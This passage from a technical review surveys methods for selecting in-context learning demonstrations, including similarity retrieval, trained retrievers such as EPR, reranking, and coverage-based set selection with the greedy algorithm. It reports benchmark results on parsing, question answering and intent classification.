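| Task (measure) | Demonstrations | Random | Nearest, general encoder | Nearest, best encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (accuracy) | 3 | 88.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| ToTTo, describing table cells (BLEU, overlap with a human's text) | 2 | 28.4 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
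| Natural Questions (exact match) | 64 | 28.6 | 40.0 | 41.6 |
| Web Questions (exact match) | 64 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 10 | 59.2 | 57.5 | 62.4 |

The last column slightly overstates the method's performance, since it reports the best of several encoders, chosen after seeing the results. On TriviaQA the general encoder did worse than random selection, and on the film reviews the four-point gain is only about one and a half times the spread between random draws. The gains on tables and on the other two question sets are far too large to be due to chance.

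Some of the gain on questions came from retrieving examples that already contained the answer. For a question about which garden the Mughal Gardens in Delhi are modelled on, the retrieved examples included the same question in slightly different words, with its answer. This is fine for someone whose task doesn't fit in a prompt, because the pool can serve as a reference book, but the size of the gain then depends on how closely the pool overlaps with the test. GPT-3 still contributed a lot, since copying the answer of the nearest question got 24.0% on Natural Questions, against 40.0% when GPT-3 answered using examples chosen by the same encoder.

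As Liu and colleagues enlarged the Natural Questions pool from 1,000 examples to 70,000, scores rose with the nearest examples but hardly changed with random ones. The order of the examples mattered little. On Natural Questions, putting the nearest example last instead of first raised the score from 41.6 to 42.8, but on the other two question sets the nearest-first order was slightly better.

### Learning which examples help

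An example can resemble the input and still be a poor demonstration. *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning* (Rubin, Herzig and Berant, 2021) includes such a case from BREAK, a dataset in which the model splits a question into simple steps. The question asks for the code of the airport with the fewest flights. A retriever trained to match the words of the output returned questions about destinations and flights, and with these demonstrations the model got the answer wrong. The paper's own method returned a question about the code of the city with the most students, which is on a different topic but needs nearly the same steps: count something for each place, find the extreme and return a code. The model got the answer right with the demonstrations this method chose.

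Their method, Efficient Prompt Retrieval (EPR), lets a language model decide which examples are useful and trains a retriever on its verdicts:

1. Take a training example with input *x* and correct output *y*.
2. Use BM25 to find 50 other examples whose outputs resemble *y*. This is possible because the correct answers are available during training.
3. Put each candidate *e* in a prompt by itself, followed by *x*, and have the language model compute the probability of *y*.
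4. Label the five candidates with the highest probability as positive and the five with the lowest as negative.
5. Repeat for the whole training set, and train a retriever to score positives above negatives.

Step 2 reduces the computation needed. Trying every pair in a training set of 44,000 examples would take about 1.9 billion model evaluations, compared with 2.2 million when each example has only 50 candidates.

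The retriever consists of two small encoders, one for new inputs and one for stored examples, and the score *s*(*x*, *e*) is the inner product of their outputs. Training minimises

−log [ exp *s*(*x*, *e*⁺) / ( exp *s*(*x*, *e*⁺) + Σ exp *s*(*x*, *e*⁻) ) ]

where *e*⁺ is a positive example and the sum covers the negatives, including examples borrowed from other inputs in the same training batch. The loss falls as the positive's score rises above the rest. After training, the program encodes the pool once, finds the highest-scoring examples for each new input and adds as many as fit in the context window, with the best one last.

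Rubin and colleagues tested this on BREAK and two semantic parsing tasks, MTOP (commands to a digital assistant) and SMCalFlow (mostly calendar requests). The model was GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion weights and a window of 2,048 tokens, and these are the percentages of outputs it got right:

| Demonstrations | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Nearest by embedding | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
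| Highest BM25 score | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| EPR | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |
| Ranked by the language model with the answer known | 43.1 | 71.6 | 73.7 |

Random demonstrations were almost useless here, as one would expect when a task has a large output vocabulary that the model can't guess. Selecting examples by plain word overlap (BM25) raised the MTOP score by 46 points, and training the retriever added another 6 to 11 points over BM25. A carefully designed fixed prompt would presumably beat a random one, but Rubin and colleagues didn't try one. The last row shows the result when the same scoring procedure is given the correct answer, and it indicates that the pool contained better examples that EPR failed to find.

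EPR, trained on labels from GPT-Neo, also worked for other models. On MTOP, GPT-3 scored 62.6% with examples chosen by EPR, compared with 52.5% with examples chosen by BM25.

Gains of this size don't carry over to easier tasks. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on five classification tasks with two to six labels, always using as many demonstrations as there were labels. BM25 beat random selection by an average of only 1.5 points with Llama 3 8B and 2.7 points with Qwen2.5 7B. Three learned selectors published between 2023 and 2025 averaged slightly less than BM25 on both models. These measurements come from a paper with a competing method, and competitors' methods rarely get the most careful tuning. Still, the small differences make sense, because six demonstrations can show every label in these tasks, which leaves little for selection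 to add.

Wang and colleagues' own method, DiSP, draws a random set of examples, one per label, instead of searching for the best ones. A small classifier then predicts whether the language model will answer correctly with that set. If the prediction is good enough, the set goes into the prompt. Otherwise, the program draws another, up to a limit. DiSP averaged 77.6% with Llama and 82.9% with Qwen, 2.8 and 2.4 points above BM25.

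### Reranking with a decision model

In *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?*, Song, Li and Xu (November 2026) replaced the trained retriever with a direct question to Jev, a decision model. Decision models are language models specialised in returning probabilities for a fixed set of options. They first retrieved the 20 nearest examples by cosine similarity. For each one, they showed Jev the task, the new input, the candidate and its label, and asked whether the candidate would be a useful demonstration. The probability of "yes" became the candidate's new score.

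They used two open decision models, JEV-9B and NeoJev-4B (with 9 and 4 billion weights), on the same five tasks as Wang and colleagues. With eight demonstrations, the average accuracies were:

| Model that answers | Nearest by embedding | Reranked by JEV-9B | Reranked by NeoJev-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64.1 | 67.5 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 73.8 | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.0 | 80.8 | 81.5 |
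| Qwen3 8B | 81.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |

The two smallest models gained between 3.3 and 6.3 points, and the larger Qwen model gained 1.2 to 1.5. With a single demonstration, reranking made Llama 3.2 1B worse on average. Demonstrations can also lower this model's accuracy. On film-review sentences, it got 89.7% right with no demonstrations, 65.5% with the eight nearest, and about 61% after reranking.

Twenty extra evaluations per input require a lot of computation, so Song and colleagues distilled the decision model by training a much smaller network to imitate it. JEV-9B or NeoJev-4B scored 32 candidates for each of up to 2,000 training inputs per task. The smaller network, which has two hidden layers, then learned to reproduce both the scores and the ranking from the embeddings of the input, the candidate and the label. With four demonstrations, this version beat nearest-neighbour selection by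 3.0 to 4.2 points on the two smallest models, and by 0.6 to 1.8 points on two much larger ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is hard to interpret because the paper gives two averages for the same nearest-neighbour baseline, 74.8 and 78.5, and the gap between them is larger than the gain.

The small network also seems to generalize to tasks it wasn't trained on. When Song and colleagues trained it on four of the tasks and tested it on the fifth, it still beat nearest-neighbour selection by 1.6 to 2.0 points on average. But all five tasks have few labels, so we can't tell from the study how much reranking would add on a task like MTOP, where selection matters most.

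### Cost per call

The search takes very little compute. BM25 needs no neural network. Embedding search runs a small encoder once on the new input, then compares the result with each stored embedding. For 100,000 examples with 768 numbers each, the comparisons take about 77 million multiplications, while a language model with a billion weights does roughly a billion for every token it processes. Once trained, EPR needs the same compute as any other embedding search.

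Rubin and colleagues also tested an older approach in which the language model scored 200 random candidates for every new input. It was slow and, at 18.1% on MTOP, far worse than BM25, probably because 200 random examples seldom included a good one. Reranking 20 candidates with a decision model takes less compute but is still hard to justify for a small model. Qwen3 8B with plain nearest neighbours scored 81.7%, better than Qwen3 1.7B with the best reranking, and one call to an 8-billion-weight model takes much less compute than 20 calls to a 4-billion-weight one. The distilled network avoids this problem because it scores all 20 candidates in a single pass that takes little compute.

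For a commercial model, the larger expense is usually losing the caching discount. Putting the unchanging instructions first keeps at least that part of the prompt cached.

### Near-duplicates

Similarity search scores each example separately. If the bank's pool holds 200 versions of "Where is my new card?", the prompt for a customer who writes "My new card came but where do I activate it?" may contain ten demonstrations about late deliveries and none about activation. Nine of the ten add almost no information, and together the ten push the model towards the wrong label. EPR has the same weakness because its training scores each candidate alone. Rubin and colleagues left the interaction between examples to future work.

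The simplest way to avoid repetition is to skip any candidate that is too similar to an example already in the prompt. *GPT-FinRE* (2023), which extracts relations between companies, people and other entities from financial text, adds variety by supplementing the retrieved examples with random ones from every possible class. This works when an input has only a few plausible classes. Song and colleagues build the set one example at a time and keep the four most promising combinations at each step, but their score uses an average of the examples' embeddings, so it doesn't directly penalise repetition. A more thorough solution is to choose a set of examples that together cover all the parts of the input.

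### Similar topics, different procedures

In many classification tasks, inputs that look alike usually have the same label, but two problems that require several steps of reasoning can look alike and need different solutions. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested this with demonstrations that included written-out reasoning. For each new problem, they ranked the training problems by the cosine similarity of the questions, then built one prompt from the most similar and one from the least similar. They averaged the results over five models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

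The most similar examples consistently gave the best results on the bank messages of Banking-77, where the demonstrations had no reasoning. They did worse than the least similar examples or the original, unselected set on geometry, number theory and questions about detective novels. This held for models trained to reason at length as well as for ordinary ones.

One of their geometry problems has a right-angled triangle with short sides of 60 and 80. A line from the right angle meets the longest side at 90 degrees and cuts it into two pieces, and the task is to find the length of the longer piece. The longest side is 100, and the triangle containing the longer piece has the same shape as the whole triangle, so the piece is 80 × 80/100 = 64. The retrieved example also asks for a length in a figure made of right-angled triangles, but its triangles have 60-degree angles, and its solution halves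 24 to get 12, then halves 12 to get 6. A model that imitates the halving gets the wrong answer.

Written-out reasoning in a demonstration gives a model more to copy by mistake. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, ran Llama 3 8B on 1,319 school maths problems 45 times, each time with a different demonstration. Overall accuracy varied by only about 4 points, but the model got 85% of the problems right with some demonstrations and wrong with others. In one wrong answer, it reused a fact from the demonstration, that a jar holds 160 quarters. Yan and colleagues didn't vary how similar the demonstration was to the problem, but it seems likely that a model copies such details more easily when the two cover similar topics.

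Selecting examples by similarity can also fail outside text. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) reports that robot control policies succeeded in 77.5% of runs across seven tasks when demonstrations were chosen for their measured effect on success, compared with 65.7% when they were chosen by similarity and 67.5% when they were chosen at random.

One reply is to search by method instead of topic. In *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents* (2025), embedding search for records of similar procedures achieved 84% precision in familiar settings but 59% when the procedure involved unfamiliar objects. The drop was only 11 points when a language model first rewrote each record as an abstract description of the procedure. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), retrieving procedures taken from earlier solutions improved several reasoning models on maths, science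 and coding. The other reply is to train the retriever to select useful examples, as EPR does. However, the evidence for EPR comes from parsing, where the correct output shows the structure directly. Maths answers can't be compared in this way, since two unrelated problems can both have the answer 64.

### Gaps in the pool

A similarity search returns examples even when none of them fit the input. If the pool has no message about swallowed cards, the nearest examples will be about stolen cards or cash withdrawals, and the model will see several demonstrations of the wrong labels. Rubin and colleagues found that 84.5% of outputs on MTOP had the same structure as one of the demonstrations, apart from names and other details. Of those outputs, 71.6% were correct, compared with 23.4% of outputs with a new structure. The new cases may also have been harder in other ways, but a gap that large suggests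 that the model was mostly filling in templates from the pool.

It helps if the system can tell when it has found no good examples. The crudest way is to set a minimum similarity score, and inputs that fall below it can go to a person or a stronger model. DiSP attaches a warning when no set of demonstrations passes its classifier, or when the input looks unsolvable from the start. Wang and colleagues found that 88.3% of the inputs with a warning were ones the model almost never got right with any random set of demonstrations. But only 2.2% of all inputs got a warning, while these hard inputs made up between 4% and 41% of each test set, so most of them got no warning. Not all hard inputs indicate a gap in the pool, since some are ambiguous or beyond the model's ability.

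The lasting fix is to add the missing examples. When a staff member corrects a wrong label, the message and its correct label can go straight into the pool, so the next message about a swallowed card will have a match. This doesn't require retraining the model or rewriting the prompt, though a learned retriever may need retraining if the pool changes a lot.

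## Selecting examples that together cover the parts of an input

When similarity search fills a prompt with near-duplicates, the prompt may lack examples of some parts of the input, even though the pool covers them all. *Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) illustrates this with the calendar request "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The most similar stored requests ask for a meeting with Jim tomorrow and an appointment with Jim for tomorrow. They are paraphrases of each other, and neither shows how to look up someone's manager. With these two in the prompt, the model entered the manager as if that were a name. The researchers then replaced one of them with a request for a meeting with Doug and his boss next week, which is less similar overall but has an answer that uses a function called FindManager. With that example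 in the prompt, the model handled the original request correctly.

The stored examples closest to an input tend to contain the same parts of it, so selecting them can leave other parts uncovered. This happens more often when the input has many parts, because a single example rarely contains all of them.

### The coverage problem and the greedy algorithm

Let *S* be the set of parts in the input, such as its words or the pieces of the query it calls for. For a set *Z* of stored examples, let

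*f*(*Z*) = the number of parts in *S* that at least one example in *Z* shows

The problem is to choose *Z* from the pool, with at most *M* examples, so that *f*(*Z*) is as large as possible. Trying every set is hopeless, since there are about 24 billion billion ways to choose 8 examples from 1,000. The usual solution is a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. For each example in the pool, count the parts of the input that it shows and that no chosen example shows yet.
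3. Add the example with the highest count. If several tie, take the one most similar to the input.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set has *M* examples.

If the set is not yet full but no example left in the pool adds a new part, Gupta and colleagues start a new round in which every part counts as uncovered again.

Take the CFQ question "What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed" (the grammar is CFQ's own). It has five parts that a model could get wrong: the relation "produced by", the type "art director", the relation "employed", the clause that begins with "that", and the pair "M1 and M2", which needs two separate lines in the query. Suppose the pool contains these five invented questions:

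| | Stored question | Words shared | Parts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | What was produced by a film director that M1 employed | 9 | produced by, employed, that-clause |
| B | What was produced by a actor that M1 employed | 8 | produced by, employed, that-clause |
| C | Was M3 produced by a film director that M2 employed | 8 | produced by, employed, that-clause |
| D | Was M3 a art director | 4 | art director |
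| E | Did M3 influence M1 and M2 | 3 | pair |

When the prompt has room for three examples, selection by shared words picks A, B and C, which together show three of the five parts. The greedy algorithm also picks A first. B and C show no parts that A doesn't, so it picks D and E next, and the prompt then shows all five parts.

The greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best set. Suppose there are six parts and room for two examples. One example shows parts 1, 2 and 3, another shows 4, 5 and 6, and a third shows 1, 2, 4 and 5. The algorithm takes the third example first because it shows the most parts. Adding either of the others then brings the total to only five, while the first two examples together would have shown all six.

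There is a limit to how badly it can do, however. Suppose the best possible set of *M* examples shows *B* parts, and the greedy set so far shows *g*. At least *B* − *g* of the best set's parts are then still missing. The *M* examples in the best set show all of these between them, so at least one shows (*B* − *g*)/*M* or more, and the greedy algorithm's next choice adds at least as many. Each step therefore closes at least 1/*M* of the remaining gap. After *M* steps, the gap is at most

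*B* (1 − 1/*M*)ᴹ < *B*/*e*

so the greedy set always shows at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best set shows. With two examples the guarantee is 75%, and with eight it is 65.6%.

The proof depends on two properties of *f*. Adding an example must never lower it, and an example must never add more to a large set than it would have added to a smaller set inside it:

*f*(*X* ∪ {*z*}) − *f*(*X*) ≥ *f*(*Y* ∪ {*z*}) − *f*(*Y*) whenever *X* ⊆ *Y*

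This second property, diminishing returns, is called submodularity. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the guarantee holds for every function that has both properties and is zero for the empty set. The number of covered parts is such a function. A language model's accuracy may not be, because an extra example can lower it, and two examples may help only when used together. The guarantee therefore applies only to coverage, and a prompt with excellent coverage can still produce a wrong answer.

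The algorithm also needs a list of the input's parts, which is usually the hard step.

### Dynamic least-to-most prompting

Drozdov and colleagues find the parts of an input by parsing its grammar. Their method, dynamic least-to-most prompting, adapts least-to-most prompting, which solved SCAN, to tasks whose required knowledge doesn't fit in one prompt. It uses the parse to choose demonstrations, then has the model answer a series of simpler questions that lead up to the original question.

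The language model does the parsing itself, using a separate prompt for each step. For the question about the art director, it first marks the noun phrases "a art director" and "M1 and M2". Once placeholders replace them, the question becomes "What was produced by N1 that N2 employed". The model next marks "N1 that N2 employed" as a unit containing a clause. It then finds the verb phrases, labels the parts of speech and reduces the verbs to "produce" and "employ". A few lines of ordinary code assemble the results into a tree.

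The program then makes an anonymised copy of the tree, in which V stands for a verb, N for a noun and M for a named entity:

```
What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed
What V N that M and M V
```

It uses the two versions to search the pool in two ways. Top-down matching looks for examples with the same sentence structure. It starts with the whole anonymised tree, and if no stored question matches, it simplifies part of the tree and tries again. In this example, it could reduce "M and M" to "M" so that question A in the table above matches. The search favours examples that match large pieces of the tree.

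Bottom-up matching looks for examples that contain the input's phrases, so that the prompt shows "art director", "produced by" and "employed" at least once each. If several examples contain a phrase, the program picks one that uses it in a similar structure if possible. For the larger phrase "M1 and M2 employed", it picks an example with "M1 and M2 produced" over one with "art director employed", because the first has the same pattern of two entities and a verb. Both searches use hand-written rules rather than the greedy algorithm, so the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to them.

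A CFQ question gets between 4 and 35 demonstrations, depending on its complexity. They follow 12 fixed examples of very simple questions, each with an explanation of how its parts translate. The model then works through the simpler questions one by one, as it did with SCAN commands. Drozdov and colleagues write out this procedure for a longer question, and for the art director it would run roughly like this:

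```
What was produced by a art director
→ ?x0 produced_by ?x1 . ?x1 a art_director

What was produced by a art director that M1 employed
→ ?x0 produced_by ?x1 . ?x1 a art_director . M1 employed ?x1

What was produced by a art director that M1 and M2 employed
→ ?x0 produced_by ?x1 . ?x1 a art_director . M1 employed ?x1 . M2 employed ?x1
```

Every step is a complete question because CFQ phrases can't be translated separately. In this question, "a art director" becomes "?x1 a art_director", but in a question about "a art director and editor of M0", the same words become "?x0 art_directed M0".

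### What selection contributes to the results

With a pool of 1,000 examples, about 1% of the training data, the method got 95.0% of CFQ questions right, averaged over three splits of the data that test new combinations. The best earlier system, a specialised network trained on the full training set, got 90.9%. The 1% excludes more than 150 additional worked examples in the parsing prompts, which also required human work.

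On COGS the method scored 99.2% with its hand-chosen pool of 89 demonstrations, compared with 99.5% for the best of the trained systems. Each sentence got only one to three demonstrations from the pool, in addition to 28 fixed ones. About 1.4 points of the method's score came from a program that added missing closing brackets to the model's answers.

Drozdov and colleagues also compared three kinds of prompt on 500 CFQ questions. Ordinary demonstrations got 80.8% right, chain-of-thought prompting (demonstrations with written-out reasoning) got 87.2%, and dynamic least-to-most prompting got 94.4%. This comparison doesn't measure the value of selection, because all three methods chose demonstrations separately for each question. The two simpler methods used a crude form of greedy coverage, picking examples one at a time and favouring those with words that no earlier pick contained. They also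 used voting, which takes the most common of 16 answers, and without it they scored 69.8% and 75.4%. Dynamic least-to-most prompting selected examples differently, but it also decomposed the question and used fixed, explained examples.

A smaller test, on 100 questions, added the components one by one:

| Prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen by matching parses | 55 |
| The same, with brackets that mark each question's structure | 67 |
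| The same, with simpler questions answered in sequence | 83 |
| The same, with the 12 fixed, explained examples | 99 |

All four versions selected examples by parse in the same way, so the other components account for the rise from 55 to 99. Before it answered in steps, the model often left out some combinations when a question asked whether several people had each done several things. Answering in steps eliminated these errors. No version used a fixed prompt, so the test can't show how much of the 55 was due to selection.

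The study's best evidence on selection is the drop in accuracy with a pool of only 15 examples, which in effect fixed the prompt. Decomposition, brackets and explained examples stayed in place, so the demonstrations supplied something the other components could not. But the drop probably overstates the advantage of selection over a good fixed prompt, because the 15 examples were chosen at random. The COGS result shows how much careful choice can help when the pool is small.

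### Varying only the selection method

Levy, Bogin and Berant (2022), in *Diverse Demonstrations Improve In-context Compositional Generalization*, ran a cleaner test by changing only how they chose the demonstrations. They used the same model as Drozdov and colleagues, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 (also called Codex), with 24 demonstrations and no decomposition.

The paper's main method, Cover-LS, covers parts of the output instead of the input. The correct output is unknown, so a smaller model, T5, first predicts it after fine-tuning on the training data. Even a wrong prediction may contain many of the right pieces. Cover-LS breaks the predicted program into local structures, which are connected pieces of its tree, such as a function and its argument. Going from the largest structure to the smallest, it checks whether any chosen example already contains each one. If none does, it adds the most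 similar example that contains it, then removes all other examples with the same overall template from the pool. A simpler version, Cover-Utt, does the same with the words of the input and needs no prediction.

The hardest tests come from SMCalFlow-CS, a version of the calendar task. Its training data has many requests about meetings and many about who reports to whom, but few that involve both. The test requests all involve both. The table also includes GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, and COVR-10, an artificial language with a small vocabulary. Scores are percentages of exactly correct programs, from three runs of 100 questions each:

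| Demonstrations | GeoQuery, new templates | GeoQuery, longer outputs | SMCalFlow-CS, 32 mixed examples | SMCalFlow-CS, no mixed examples | COVR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.7 | 30.7 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 69.4 |
| Most similar (BM25) | 78.0 | 64.3 | 50.3 | 17.0 | 61.8 |
| Cover-Utt | 82.1 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 35.3 | 78.1 |
| Cover-LS | 85.3 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 0.3 | 64.4 |

With 32 mixed examples in the training data, choosing demonstrations that covered the input's structures raised accuracy from 50.3% to 73.5%. On the full test set, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 75.1%. Four demonstrations chosen by Cover-LS did about as well as 24 chosen by similarity. Coverage also helped on ordinary test questions, but by only two to four points.

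Levy and colleagues also measured how much of the correct program appeared in the prompts. In the version of SMCalFlow-CS with eight mixed examples, the most similar demonstrations contained 93.1% of the program's individual symbols, and those chosen by Cover-LS contained 95.0%. The difference was much larger for local structures, 70.0% against 86.8%. Accuracy rose from 34.0% with the most similar demonstrations to 53.3% with Cover-LS. The model evidently benefited from seeing how symbols fit together, not only from seeing each symbol. Counting symbol names alone therefore underestimates how many demonstrations a task like this requires, at least for a 2022 model.

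When T5 was fine-tuned with demonstrations in its input, choosing them for coverage lowered accuracy unless the coverage was weakened. Training demonstrations that closely resembled the target taught the model to copy large pieces, which failed on new combinations. On a simplified version of the test with 32 mixed examples, a model that trained and answered with Cover-LS demonstrations scored 53.8%, compared with 59.4% for a model with no demonstrations. When training used random examples that shared only single symbols with the target, the score rose to 61.5%.

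### Coverage without a trained predictor

Cover-LS needs a fine-tuned model for every task. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by treating each token of the input as a part. An encoder gives every token an embedding that depends on its sentence, so "manager" in one request can match "boss" in another. A stored example covers a token to the degree that its own best-matching token resembles it. If *c*(*s*, *z*) is that degree for token *s* and example *z*, the coverage of a set is

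setcov(*x*, *Z*) = Σₛ maxᵤ *c*(*s*, *u*), with *u* ranging over the examples in *Z*

Each token's score is its best match anywhere in the set, so a second example about Jim adds almost nothing. This measure also has diminishing returns, because a new example raises a token's score only by the amount its match exceeds the current best, which never falls as the set grows. The greedy algorithm therefore works here too. Gupta and colleagues call this method Set-BSR, and they call it BSR when it uses the same token matching to rank examples individually.

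They tested it on 15 datasets and seven models, normally with eight demonstrations. These are Codex's average scores on the semantic parsing tasks, with the SMCalFlow-CS test that has 32 mixed examples shown separately:

| Selection | Ordinary tests | New combinations | SMCalFlow-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.6 | 16.9 | 7.4 |
| Nearest by sentence embedding | 65.6 | 41.1 | 11.9 |
| BM25 | 68.9 | 52.8 | 29.4 |
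| EPR (trained retriever) | 72.6 | 44.3 | 21.7 |
| BSR, examples ranked singly | 71.5 | 50.9 | 31.5 |
| Set-BSR, examples chosen as a set | 74.4 | 66.2 | 61.2 |

The last two rows use the same token matching and differ only in whether the program chooses the examples as a set. Choosing them as a set added about 3 points on ordinary tests, 15 on new combinations, and 30 on SMCalFlow-CS. It also beat EPR without any training, though EPR was at a disadvantage here because its retriever was trained using the much smaller GPT-Neo.

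Across all the parsing tests, choosing examples as a set rather than individually added 9 points for Codex but less than 2 for GPT-Neo. A plausible reason is that a set spreads the pieces of the answer across several demonstrations, and a small model is poor at combining them. A small model may do better with one very similar example that it can mostly copy.

The method is fast for short inputs. With a graphics processor, selection took tens of milliseconds per input on most of the datasets, far less time than the language model took to answer. It took more than a second on several tasks with longer texts or larger pools, because the program compares every token of the input with every token in the pool.

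### When coverage hurts

Covering the wrong parts can be worse than not aiming for coverage. When the SMCalFlow-CS training data had no mixed examples, T5 got none of the mixed requests right, so Cover-LS looked for the wrong structures and scored 0.3%, compared with 17.0% for plain similarity. Choosing demonstrations that cover the words of the request, which needs no prediction, scored 35.3%. On COVR-10, random demonstrations beat both similarity and Cover-LS. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's small vocabulary.

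Covering the parts of an input can also hurt accuracy if the parts are too small. When Gupta and colleagues extended BM25 to choose a set of examples that together covered the input's single words, Codex's parsing average fell from 60.9% to 56.4%. When the parts were sequences of up to four words, choosing a set raised the average from 59.1% to 64.5%. Single words worked well for Levy and colleagues, perhaps because Cover-Utt picks the most similar example that contains each word not yet covered, which keeps every demonstration fairly close to the input.

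Loss of relevance is a wider problem, as one of Gupta's maths problems shows. It asks for the total inner volume of three boxes with walls one inch thick. All the methods compared found a stored problem about the inner volume of one such box. Only the "three" was left, and Set-BSR covered it with a problem about the total length of three sticks. Ranking examples singly instead chose a problem about the area of a window with eight panes, which is closer in method, and Codex got the right answer only with that selection. Over the whole set of maths problems the difference was tiny, 67.4% against 68.1%. It was larger in classification, where one example often shows everything the input requires. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-Neo's accuracy fell from 76.7% with examples ranked singly to 61.5% with sets.

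Li, Chaudhary and Bhaskara (2026), in *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset*, found a similar pattern with eight small open models and five demonstrations. Their method tries to rebuild the input's embedding as a sum of example embeddings. After each choice, it subtracts the part that the chosen example accounts for and searches for the best match to the remainder. On the maths questions in MathQA, this raised accuracy by 4.8 points over no demonstrations, while plain similarity raised it by 11.2. Li and colleagues suggest that many of these problems follow reusable templates, so the nearest example already shows how to solve them. Chung and colleagues found the opposite on geometry and number theory, where similar problems often needed different solutions. On two sentiment tasks, the rebuilding method and plain similarity were within about half a point of each other.

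Methods that select examples by the input's wording can't cover a requirement that the wording doesn't reveal. Gupta and colleagues describe a question whose accompanying text lacks the answer, so the correct label is "No". Token matching chose four demonstrations with similar wording, all labeled "Yes". On StrategyQA, whose questions depend on facts they don't mention, every selection method in Li's experiments did slightly worse on average than using no demonstrations.

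### Choosing which examples to label

Coverage can also help a developer build the pool. If labelling is expensive, the developer has to choose which inputs to label. *Verb-ICL* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole unlabelled collection as one input and uses the greedy algorithm to find the examples that best cover its tokens. This automates what Drozdov and colleagues did by hand for the verbs in COGS. Set-BSR then picks eight demonstrations from the labelled examples for each new input.

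The experiments used GPT-4o-mini on three semantic parsing tasks and three that extract names or facts from text. With 16 labelled examples, choosing at random gave an average score of 38.7 and choosing by coverage gave 45.0. With 64, the scores were 50.7 and 53.6. The advantage was largest on MTOP, the digital assistant task with many possible outputs, where 64 examples chosen by coverage gave 33.8% and 64 random ones gave 24.7%. Adding written notes about the model's earlier mistakes to the demonstrations raised the average with 64 examples to 56.0.

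Bai and colleagues also replaced sentence similarity with Set-BSR in the per-input step of three older methods, and the average improved every time. But with 64 examples labelled by a method called CoverICL, the change lowered the GeoQuery score from 47.4% to 37.3%, although it raised the scores on the other five tasks. A developer should therefore test both kinds of selection on their own task, even when it looks well suited to coverage.

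Other recent methods define the parts differently. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses topics, and *UCS* (2026) groups the pool into clusters and favours sets that draw on many clusters. UCS is added to an existing selector, which must still measure each example's relevance to the input.

GPT-4o-mini is far behind the leading models of late 2026, so the size of these gains may not carry over to them. A stronger model can guess more of the missing parts, which makes coverage less necessary. But it is also better at combining parts from different examples, which made coverage more valuable in Gupta's tests. The second effect seems likely to matter more for names and conventions that no model could guess.

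## Classification with dozens to thousands of labels

With similarity search, the prompt shows the model only a shortlist of the bank's 77 labels for each message. If the 20 most similar stored messages have six different labels, those six are the shortlist. Omitting the other 71 does no harm as long as the correct label is on the shortlist, so the prompt doesn't need a demonstration of every label.

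### Twenty demonstrations for 150 intents

Milios and colleagues tested this on Banking-77, Clinic-150 and HWU64, a set of requests with 64 intents. An encoder with 110 million weights, not trained on these tasks, used cosine similarity to pick demonstrations from pools of 5 or 10 labelled examples per label. The language model wrote its answer freely, and the encoder matched it to the closest name in the full label set. A prompt with 20 demonstrations could show at most 20 of Clinic-150's labels.

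The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All methods had the same labelled examples. The trained classifiers learned from them, and the language models used them as a pool for prompt examples.

| Method | Banking-77, 5 per label | 10 per label | HWU64, 5 | 10 | Clinic-150, 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the label of the nearest example | 78.4 | 85.4 | 69.9 | 75.5 | 82.5 | 84.8 |
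| SetFit (small trained encoder) | 79.9 | 84.5 | 78.4 | 83.4 | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| DeBERTa (larger model, partly fine-tuned) | 81.5 | 88.4 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 91.9 | 95.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, 20 demonstrations | 86.4 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 87.8 | 94.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 70B, 20 demonstrations | 87.6 | 90.6 | 88.2 | 89.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, full 4,000-token window | 89.0 | 92.1 | 90.6 | 91.7 | 97.6 | 98.2 |

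Even the 7-billion-parameter model beat the fine-tuned DeBERTa in every test, though the difference was negligible on Clinic-150 with 10 examples per label. The best prompts scored 6 to 11 points higher than DeBERTa with 5 examples per label and 3 to 5 points higher with 10. Doubling the labelled data roughly halved the lead, so these results are weak evidence about which method would do better for a company with thousands of labelled messages.

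The language model also did much more than copy the nearest example's label. On HWU64 with 10 examples per label, that label was correct 75.5% of the time, while the large model with a full context window reached 91.7% accuracy.

The order of demonstrations mattered more than it had for GPT-3 on factual questions. Putting the most similar demonstration last instead of first raised OPT 13B from 73.6% to 85.7% on Banking-77, and the much stronger LLaMA 65B from 88.1% to 90.7%. Embeddings also beat BM25 here, by 4.6 points on Banking-77 and 3.1 on HWU64 with Llama 2 7B.

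Milios and colleagues also used GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with more than 25 emotions. They measured this task by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of a model's uses of a label that are correct, and recall is the share of the label's true cases that the model finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

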